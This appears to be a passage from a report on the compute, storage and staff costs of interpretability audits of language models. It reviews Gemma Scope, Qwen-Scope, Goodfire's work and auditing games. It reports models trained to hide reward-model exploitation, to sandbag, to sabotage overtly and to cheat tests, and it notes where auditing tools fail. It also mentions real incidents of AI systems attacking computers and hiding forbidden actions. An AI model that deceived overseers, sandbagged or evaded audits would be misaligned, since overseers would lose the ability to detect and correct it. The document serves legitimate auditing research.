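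The SAE formula gives a similar total, 5.8 × 10²² FLOP, across every width, layer and token count in the release, assuming Google trained five versions of each SAE. Google released over 2,000 SAEs because it offered several levels of sparsity at each point. An auditor who needed only one level could cover the same layers with about a fifth of the compute.

Lieberum and colleagues also measured that training an SAE with 131,000 features on eight of Google's own chips reached 50.8% of the chips' maximum speed. The assumption of 50% therefore seems fair for single-layer SAEs trained by experienced teams, although Draye and colleagues' run on Llama suggested only about 7% for a CLT.

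Storage was the other large expense. Google saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes at each point in each layer. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as rerunning the model to regenerate them.

A public body paying retail prices might reach the opposite conclusion. At $20 per terabyte, storing those 100 tebibytes for a month would cost about $2,200, while running a 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes about 83 H100-hours, or $245. Renting storage for all 22.5 petabytes would cost about $450,000 a month, more than four times the price of training the SAEs. Google has its own data centres and presumably pays far less for disk space.

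The disks also have to be fast, because training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without leaving the chips idle requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. Google built shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same data without each reading it from disk.

### Dictionaries for larger models and several layers

In December 2025 Google released a second set of interpretability tools, for the Gemma 3 family. It covers every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). At $20 per terabyte a month, storing that much data would cost about $2.2 million a month.

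In *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), each layer has SAEs at the same three points as before, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and transcoders of the same sizes. At four layers of each model, Google also trained a wider range, including SAEs with a million features.

The announcement gives no figure for compute. If Google trained each SAE and transcoder on 8 billion tokens, as it did for many of the SAEs in the first set, the ones that cover every layer would have taken roughly 100,000 H100-hours and cost just under $300,000. This estimate excludes the wider range at four layers, the versions for chat models and the dictionaries that span several layers.

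Google trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues explain that, for a fixed number of features per layer, doubling the number of layers doubles the activation data in each batch and quadruples the CLT's weights. Without sparse kernels, the arithmetic also quadruples.

Google used sparse kernels to make the amount of arithmetic grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The weights still had to fit in memory, so Google split the decoder across many chips. It relied as little as possible on the more common method, in which every chip holds a full copy of the weights and processes a different part of the text. That method requires the chips to combine their proposed changes to every weight after each step, which takes a lot of network traffic when the dictionary is large.

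The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers and an activation width of 1,152, and Google's larger CLT for it has about 520,000 features and just under 9 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. By a rough calculation, a CLT with as many features relative to that model's layers and width would have 5.8 million features and about a trillion parameters, and training it would take the memory of more than 200 H100s.

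For the larger models, users can use a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers several layers at once. Google trained crosscoders on four layers of each model, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through. An auditor can use them to see that a concept persists from one of those layers to another, but would need other methods to work out what happened in between.

### Starting from an existing dictionary

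Google saved time on the multi-layer dictionaries by building them from its single-layer SAEs, which are quicker to train. Joining the SAEs together produced many duplicates, because different layers often represent the same concept. McDougall and colleagues instead went through the layers in order, selecting features from each SAE and excluding the closest matches to each one in later layers. The combined dictionary started with many features active at once, and training gradually reduced that number over 50,000 steps. In the crosscoder they examined, the features' directions stayed fairly similar throughout training, so much of the learning had probably already happened in the single-layer SAEs.

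Google also started the chat models' dictionaries from those it had trained on the base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It collected users' prompts from two public datasets, had the chat models answer them, and continued training the dictionaries on the results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had tested this approach on Gemma 2 in a post earlier in 2025. They found no significant difference in usefulness between continuing to train an old SAE on chat data and training a new one from scratch.

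This suggests that an auditor could update an old dictionary after a developer fine-tunes its model, though the evidence covers only chat models made from the same base model.

Even when the dictionaries are free, the later stages of analysis still require compute. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends transcoders for drawing attribution graphs but warns that the compute required can grow very large, especially for bigger models. It suggests that users may want the versions with 16,000 features, even though the wider ones allow a richer analysis.

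### A much cheaper set

Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for seven of them in April 2026. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of each model, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. The SAEs have between about 32,000 and 131,000 features, and almost all the SAEs had a negligible number of dead features at the end of training.

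Most of the saving came from training on less text. Alibaba Cloud says that the SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, a sixteenth of what Google used for many of its own. If each SAE was trained on all of this text once, the formula gives 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the whole set. That is about 430 H100-hours, or $1,300, and roughly one-eightieth of the compute used for the first Gemma Scope. Even at 7% efficiency, the cost would be about $9,000.

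Training on less text makes it harder to learn rare features. A concept that comes up once in 10 million tokens would appear about 50 times in Alibaba's text and 800 times in 8 billion tokens.

Alibaba also covered less of each model. It trained SAEs only on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) and released no transcoders, so the set cannot support the usual kind of attribution graph. Six of the seven models are base models, which few people use directly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that Alibaba trained on its own private text. Google also used private text for both of its sets, so outsiders cannot check either company's work by repeating the training exactly.

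The estimates for all five projects rest on different amounts of published information:

| Project | Layers covered | Training tokens | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 | One | 40 billion | 9,000 to 53,000, at an assumed width | $26,000 to $156,000 |
| Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet | One | Not known | No estimate, as the model's size is secret | No estimate |
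| Gemma Scope | All layers of two models, a few of a third | 4 to 16 billion per SAE | 35,000, from Google's own total | $104,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | All layers of five models | 8 billion each (assumed) | About 100,000 for part of the set | Just under $300,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | All layers of seven models | 0.5 billion | 430 | $1,300 |

For OpenAI, the lower figures assume that sparse kernels achieved their full theoretical saving.

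### Frontier models in 2026

The most capable models have grown well beyond those in the table, and developers mostly report their findings from interpreting them. Some of this work now appears in system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models. The finding Lindsey cites about Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning comes from the system card it shares with Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI has reported a related change, that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

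Lindsey's team has also put significant effort into investigating specific incidents. In some, AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Another took place during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AISI. The investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation prompted the decision. Investigating a single incident this way probably takes more researcher time than computing power, but Lindsey does not say what either costs.

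A government therefore can't work out the cost of auditing a model like Mythos 5.2 from these disclosures. It can calculate what a dictionary of a given size would cost, but it doesn't know whether Anthropic trained one that large or relied on other tools, such as the natural language autoencoders it used on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Costs missing from the reports

Staff time is the largest gap in what developers report. Author lists give only a rough idea of it, because they don't show how long each person worked or how many unlisted engineers helped. Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet lists 26 authors, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists nine, the Gemma Scope paper lists ten and the Gemma Scope 2 paper lists six. Ten specialists at a leading AI company would together earn more than $104,000, the cost of renting the computing for Gemma Scope, within a few months.

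*Gemma Scope 2* had six authors, who adapted training software that colleagues had written for the first set. OpenAI wrote its own kernels, and Google built its own system for reading data. An auditor can now start from free software, but might still have to adapt it to the developer's servers.

The reported figures also mostly leave out failed and exploratory runs. Anthropic trained many smaller SAEs to decide how to divide its compute between features and text, then tried several learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. OpenAI also ran extensive small-scale trials. Google's total for Gemma Scope is less than a tenth above the compute calculated for the released SAEs, so either Google discarded very few runs or its total does not count them.

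### Google's doubts about the investment

After spending this much on SAEs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of basic research on them in 2025. Smith and colleagues explain that the team had tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Simple probes detected these requests almost perfectly, but classifiers built from a few SAE features did clearly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

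The team had several reasons to change course, not just one experiment. Other groups had reported disappointing results when they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team also had no list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, and had come to doubt that such a list exists. They reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, someone should by then have found more tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

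Nanda's team announced its wider turn to practical problems at the end of 2025. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now chooses tasks on which researchers can measure progress. Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Neither company has given up on SAEs. Smith and colleagues still recommend them for exploring a model's unexplained behaviour, and used them to find misleading patterns in their test data. Google released Gemma Scope 2 after changing its priorities, in the hope that others would find it useful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes new work on SAEs from June 2026. Alibaba uses SAEs to develop its models, for example to find out why a model slips into Chinese when answering in English. It also says that using SAE features to generate safety training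 data made the data about 15 times more efficient, though this figure comes from its own product announcement.

Google's experience strengthens the case for trying a probe before paying for an SAE. Smith and colleagues also suggest training lower-quality SAEs if that would greatly reduce the upfront cost. Qwen-Scope shows how low the computing cost can be, and an auditor could use a similar set of SAEs to decide which layers to train larger ones on.

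## What outside researchers have managed on open-weight models

Researchers can study open-weight models without a developer's permission, so their work shows what an auditor could do if access were not a barrier. Small teams have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on single layers of some of the largest open models, and academic projects often use less than $10,000 worth of computing. Tracing a computation through every layer is much harder, and the best-known free tool for it supports models of up to 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the largest open models.

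### One layer of a very large model

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services, released two SAEs in 2025 for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* calls them the first public SAEs for a model of that size. Goodfire trained one on R1's activations from a general reasoning dataset and the other on activations from mathematics problems. Some features matched behaviors typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking after a mistake.

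Few independent researchers can run a model as large as R1, so Goodfire also published the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Anyone can use these to guess what a feature stands for, but testing the guess still requires running the model.

Goodfire did not say how many tokens or chips it used, but it described two unexpected results that show why a new kind of model can take up extra staff time. Both came from steering, which means turning a feature up or down to see how the model's output changes. Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a response, but steering R1 worked only when it began after the model's stock opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Turning some features up too far also made R1 return to its original behaviour, whereas other models usually become fixated on the feature's concept. An auditor who didn't know about these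 quirks could wrongly conclude that a feature had no effect.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes later work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful SAE on a small model, but a model this large needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. For a first pass, the team recorded one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, which is consistent with the 43 terabytes calculated earlier for uncompressed activations of a similar width.

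The main difficulty was speed. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example speed for a naive approach, the recording would have taken 347 days. Goodfire instead modified SGLang, a free inference server, which is a program that runs a model for many users at once. Inference servers are fast because they batch text from different users, cut long passages into chunks and divide the model among several chips, but these techniques make it harder to tell which activation belongs to which token.

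The model was split across eight chips, so Goodfire recorded activations at a point where the chips had already combined their results. The software copied each activation to a spare area of chip memory, and a separate process moved it to the server's ordinary memory so that the model could keep running. Another process then sorted the activations by passage and wrote them to disk. The team also saved time by running the model on existing text, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one.

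With these changes, a server with eight chips processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten servers could finish the job in six hours, or about 480 chip-hours. Goodfire does not name the chips, but that much time would cost about $1,400 on H100s or $3,300 on H200s at the late-2026 prices used above. Goodfire estimates that a more naive method would have taken the same hardware closer to a week, which would cost around $40,000 on H100s. A few months of an engineer's pay could use up that saving, so these changes make most sense for a team that will record activations repeatedly.

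Goodfire's speed also suggests that some of the earlier estimates are too low. Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. If Goodfire's chips were H100s or H200s, which have the same peak speed, they ran at about 11% of it. The earlier estimates assumed 50%, so collecting activations could cost more than four times as much as estimated. That would still be far less than the cost of training the frontier-scale CLT.

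Goodfire trained an SAE on the recordings and used it to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote. The post shows selected examples but doesn't report the SAE's size, its error or the staff time involved. Goodfire has a commercial interest in making this work look good, and the post also advertises jobs. The work is good evidence that a small company can do the engineering, but weaker evidence that the SAE would reveal a hidden problem.

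### A million features on one chip

Chip memory limits how large a dictionary a small team can train, and the two running averages described earlier usually take up half of the memory used in training. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, Goodfire's chanind-goodfire tested eleven ways of storing the numbers less precisely. Storing the weights in 16 bits and the running averages in 8 reduced the memory needed to train an SAE with 262,144 features from 50 gibibytes to 22 and made training 1.4 times as fast.

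A second technique saves memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. Together, the two techniques made it possible to train an SAE with 1,048,576 features on a single H100 that also held the model under study. This run lasted only 200 steps, so it showed that the SAE would fit in memory but not that its features would be useful. The quality tests went up to 524,288 features and covered only one layer in each of two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B.

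Larger models have wider activations, so a dictionary with the same number of features takes more memory. For the frontier model in the worked example, 8-bit averages would cut the H100s needed for a million-feature SAE from three to two. If the method also worked for CLTs, which Goodfire didn't test, the largest one would need about 510 chips instead of 1,350.

Training with 8-bit averages made the SAE for Gemma 23 times worse at rebuilding the unusually large activations at the start of a text, which Goodfire had left out of the training data. Yet the SAE's scores on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks barely changed. Stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random so that small changes aren't always lost, reduced the error to about twice the normal level with almost no overhead.

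A similar problem arose with JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs. The 8-bit averages left about 70 features active per token instead of 17, and the training error didn't reveal the change. In a single short test, storing the averages for the JumpReLU thresholds at full precision largely fixed the problem. A public body could use these methods to save money, but it would need someone who knew to check for such failures.

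### The scale of academic projects

Training one dictionary for a small model usually takes a single chip about a day or less. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports 24 hours per SAE on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare a model's features at different points in its training. Training a crosscoder on an A100 took about six hours for two points and about twelve for three.

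Testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can take more compute than training them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training 16 SAEs took 84 H100-hours, while evaluating them took at least 500. Most of the difference came from testing each SAE at 11 or 28 points during its training. An auditor who tested only finished SAEs would need far less compute, since most individual tests took 40 minutes or less.

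Whole projects take hundreds or thousands of chip-hours. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used about 800 hours on B200s to train transcoders, including debugging. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours for all the experiments in their paper, excluding exploratory runs. The research programme behind *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) used about 2,000 chip-hours, including analyses that the paper left out.

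The costs below use the same late-2026 rental prices as before. The A100s are priced as H100s, which probably overstates their cost.

| Project | Work included | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | One crosscoder | 6 to 12 A100-hours | Under $40 |
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | One SAE | 24 A100-hours | About $70 |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | Training 16 SAEs | 84 H100-hours | About $250 |
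| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | Testing them | 500 to 650 H100-hours | $1,500 to $1,900 |
| *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* | Transcoders, including debugging | 800 B200-hours | $7,600 |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | All reported experiments | 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours | $6,900 to $8,300 |
| *Same Targets, Different Computation* | A whole research programme | 2,000 A100- or H100-hours | $5,900 |

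A few months of a researcher's salary would exceed any of these amounts. Not all of the work is independent of AI companies, since Piotrowski works at Anthropic and Shabalin took part in its fellowship programme, which helped fund the research.

Small budgets also limit what researchers can study. For *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), researchers at first covered only six of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, because they ran short of memory. They later trained transcoders for all 32 layers, but with only 4,096 features each. In the first layer, 99% of the features died until the researchers removed the penalty on active features for that layer.

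In a larger project, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The team, most of them at Meta, used 32 H200 GPUs. They made an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning, then trained a classifier to spot mistaken steps from the graphs' structure.

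On arithmetic problems, the classifier ranked a mistaken step above a correct one 92% of the time. The best simpler method did so 76% of the time, and probes did little better than chance. On school math word problems, the gap was smaller, 70% to 63%. Google found that simple probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, so the right tool seems to depend on the task.

Zhao and colleagues say their method needs too much computing for everyday use. When they set it to catch 95% of the arithmetic mistakes, it also flagged 37% of the correct steps. Only about 1% of all steps were mistaken, so most of its flags were false alarms. The patterns that signalled an error also differed between types of task, so an auditor might have to collect new labelled examples for every kind of reasoning.

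Spending more on a larger dictionary may not make its features more reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random numbers used to start training. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder. With a million features, only about 22,000 did. A dictionary 32 times as large gave little more than twice as many repeatable features, and about half of the repeatable features in the largest dictionary closely matched single neurons.

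A developer and an auditor who each trained a large transcoder on the same model could get mostly different features, even if neither made a mistake. This could cause disputes in an audit. They would need to agree on one transcoder, or rely only on findings that held up in both.

### Shared tools and their limits

Free software saves outside researchers much of the work of building their own tools. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that makes attribution graphs and lets users test them by changing features. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source tools stopped at 2 billion. The model has to fit on one chip. Transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

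Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed circuit-tracer with guidance from Anthropic staff. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the research group Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and explore graphs without writing code. Users of the website don't need their own chips. Small models also run on Google Colab, an online service for running code.

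The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) offers remote access to much larger models. Northeastern University leads the project, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers can read or change activations by sending experiments to its servers, which have hosted models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. In late 2025, Hanna and colleagues planned to let circuit-tracer run on NDIF, but this would not by itself remove the need for transcoders.

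Circuit-tracer relies on already-trained transcoders, which Google supplied for Gemma models. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied open transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters, with those for the largest model coming from Gemma Scope 2. The two open CLTs in their study were for models with only 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. Outsiders can train their own CLTs with a free library from Draye and colleagues, who report using it on models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their funders include the German and Canadian governments and several philanthropic organisations. The ByteDance-led team described earlier reached 8 billion parameters, using 128 chips.

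The models whose circuits outsiders can trace are much smaller than the biggest open ones. Kimi K2 Thinking is about 70 times as large as the biggest model circuit-tracer supports. Goodfire's 33 terabytes held one set of activations, and recording the input and output of the MLP in each of the model's 61 layers would take about 4,000 terabytes. Someone would then have to train and check the transcoders for all 61 layers.

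The largest open models, such as R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, are also harder to study because their mixture-of-experts layers contain far more neurons in total. In most layers, these models replace the single MLP with many smaller ones and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a fairly small model of this type, has about 131,000 neurons per layer, compared with about 10,000 in Gemma 3 4B.

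Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron. Meeting that minimum for the Qwen model would require over half a million features in every layer. In practice, they advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models at all. Their main experiments covered only dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, so this advice rests on limited evidence.

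### Open models as stand-ins for the frontier

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months on most measures. The most relevant estimate for governments is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months before GLM-5.2. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

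AISI cautions that its results apply only to cybersecurity. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't try to maximize their performance. The results don't show whether open models will soon match the large jumps in ability that AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Barry, found a longer lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

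By these measures, a leading open model is a reasonable substitute for a closed model from three to seven months earlier. Auditors could use the open model to practise, test their software and estimate costs. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights, which open models provide.

The models that outsiders have studied in most detail are much further behind today's leading models. Zhao's team traced reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, and the jailbreak study used a model from 2023. Both are also far smaller than the leading models. Evidence from them may be of little use for understanding newer behaviour, such as solving hard problems without writing out the reasoning.

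Two models with similar test scores can work differently inside, and outsiders can't check how closely an open model's internals resemble a closed one's. Methods developed on open models are therefore more likely to carry over to closed ones than the findings are. If researchers find features for deception in Kimi, an auditor still has to check whether Claude or GPT has anything comparable.

Using these methods on a closed model would take extra work, because closed models run on private software. Goodfire could read and change the server code that ran Kimi K2 Thinking. An auditor of a closed model would need the developer's engineers to add tools for recording activations, or to explain the system well enough for the auditor to add them. The auditor would also have to check that the recorded activations came from the right model and layer.

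## Experiments on which tools auditors need to find a hidden problem

Auditors can look for a hidden flaw by questioning a model with little more than an ordinary computer, but using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may require renting over a thousand chips. Researchers run auditing games to learn which tools are worth paying for. One team trains a model to have a flaw and hide it, and other teams or AI agents try to find the flaw without knowing what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the others. So far, cheaper tools have mostly matched or beaten sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in these games. But planted flaws may be easier to see inside a model than flaws that arise naturally.

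### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its training. It first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this. Auditors might easily notice that the model favored recipes with chocolate, but to succeed they had to discover that it did so to exploit reward models' errors.

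*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes an auditing game in which three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, and SAEs were among the tools that led them to it. Later runs with AI agents suggest that the SAEs helped for a reason that had little to do with interpreting the model's internals, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that an SAE is worth its cost.

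Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It won 13% of the time, and both the interpretability tools and the search engine were key to winning. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same text as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

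An auditor with access to the training data could therefore search it directly instead of using the SAE. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game in 2026, agents that could search the pretraining text (the large body of text a model learns from first) did well without looking inside the model. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later stages of training and mostly looked there. Searching text takes little compute, but a developer may be as reluctant to share its training data as its weights.

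When agents had no access to the training data, only natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, helped much. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA found the hidden problem 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no feature for the idea of reward-model bias.

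An NLA is expensive to train, though much less so than a CLT. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took 36 hours on 16 H100s. Those 576 H100-hours would cost about $1,700 at the same rental price as before. If the cost rises in proportion to the parameters used per token, this stage would take about 2,100 H100-hours, or $6,300, for a frontier model that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

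Memory could be a bigger obstacle than price. An NLA consists of one full copy of the model and a second copy cut off at the layer under study. Training both for a trillion-parameter model, studied at its middle layer, would fill the memory of about 300 H100s at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. The auditor would also need the developer's permission to train copies of its model, which goes well beyond permission to read activations.

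An auditor may also need more than one NLA. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the Haiku model picked up the motive, but others trained on layers two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only specific biases. Longer training doesn't always help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that all its test scores rose early in training, but some auditing scores could later fall. An auditor could save money by stopping training early, but would need good tests to know when to stop.

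### AI agents and AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents to compare tools on a much larger set of flaws, because an agent can repeat an audit with no memory of the answer and a person can't. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit their flaws.

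The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use at most one extra tool. In each investigation, it wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
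| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. In the second, it writes what the user might say next, and in the third, it continues an answer whose opening words the auditor has chosen. All three can draw out things the model would not say in an ordinary reply. The tools helped only when a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts and returned all the results together. The agent didn't use text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. A public chat service may not allow these techniques, so even a black-box auditor might have to ask for special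 access.

White-box tools helped with the easier models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

The agent often had the right evidence but failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A skilled person might have done better, so these results could understate how much the same tools would help a human auditor.

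The agent itself costs very little to run. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus, so writing 25,000 tokens costs about 63 cents. Haiku is cheaper. The text the agent reads and the chips that run the suspect model cost extra.

The success of cheap questioning depends heavily on how much the model reveals about itself. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for planted biases in 163 medical models. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it by questioning (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) similarly found that when a model explains its decisions faithfully, prompting predicts its behaviour at least as well as any white-box method.

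The case for paying for white-box tools is therefore strongest for models that don't disclose their flaws when questioned, but AuditBench's tools did worst on those models. On models that had learned their flaw from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, agents succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on average. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so spending more on any of them would have helped very little.

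A newer method, which retrains only a limited number of parameters, seems more promising. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models that it fully tested, which were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. It had screened 13 models and dropped six because the planted flaw did not show clearly enough. If some of the larger models have the same problem, part of the failure in AuditBench may be due to the benchmark rather than the tools.

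### Clearing harmless models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so an agent is not penalised for always suspecting one. A real auditor also has to recognise when a model is fine. AISI tested this in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

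After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had cleared one of the two sandbagging models and suspected all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

The team's probes had flagged the sandbagging model that the team cleared. The probes took little compute, but they also gave false alarms on other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Checking more carefully which words triggered the probes might have given the team more confidence in them, and would have taken more staff time but very little extra compute.

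The most useful method was also cheap. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct solution to a task restored its full performance on that task. The same training also improved some harmless models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove sandbagging even where nobody can reliably detect it. The auditing team ran out of time to try it on every task, so it missed evidence against the second sandbagging model.

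The 240 person-hours equal about six weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent preparing the methods. The team did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues tried Goodfire's free SAE for Llama 3.3 70B on the two sandbaggers. Some of the most active features looked suspicious, including ones for programming errors and hedging. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model was one for refusing unethical requests, which could also have been mistaken for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

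Open misbehaviour takes much less work to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a Claude model, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work without trying to hide it. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. One researcher then identified all five models correctly within two hours, without interpretability tools. He plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, so an outsider might need longer.

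The automated part of that audit caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It flagged the relevant conversations for the other two, but the averages and overall summary obscured this evidence. Anthropic's earlier red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review many worrying transcripts. Agents may ease a shortage of specialists, but some of the work still requires them.

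Automated auditors can also report hidden quirks in models that have none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor examined answers from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model and had to judge whether the model had a hidden quirk. It correctly found none in only 8% to 53% of trials, depending on the prompt given to Llama. With the prompt that gave the 8% figure, the auditor's wrong answers typically described the model as trying to maximise user engagement, which is vague enough to fit almost any chatbot.

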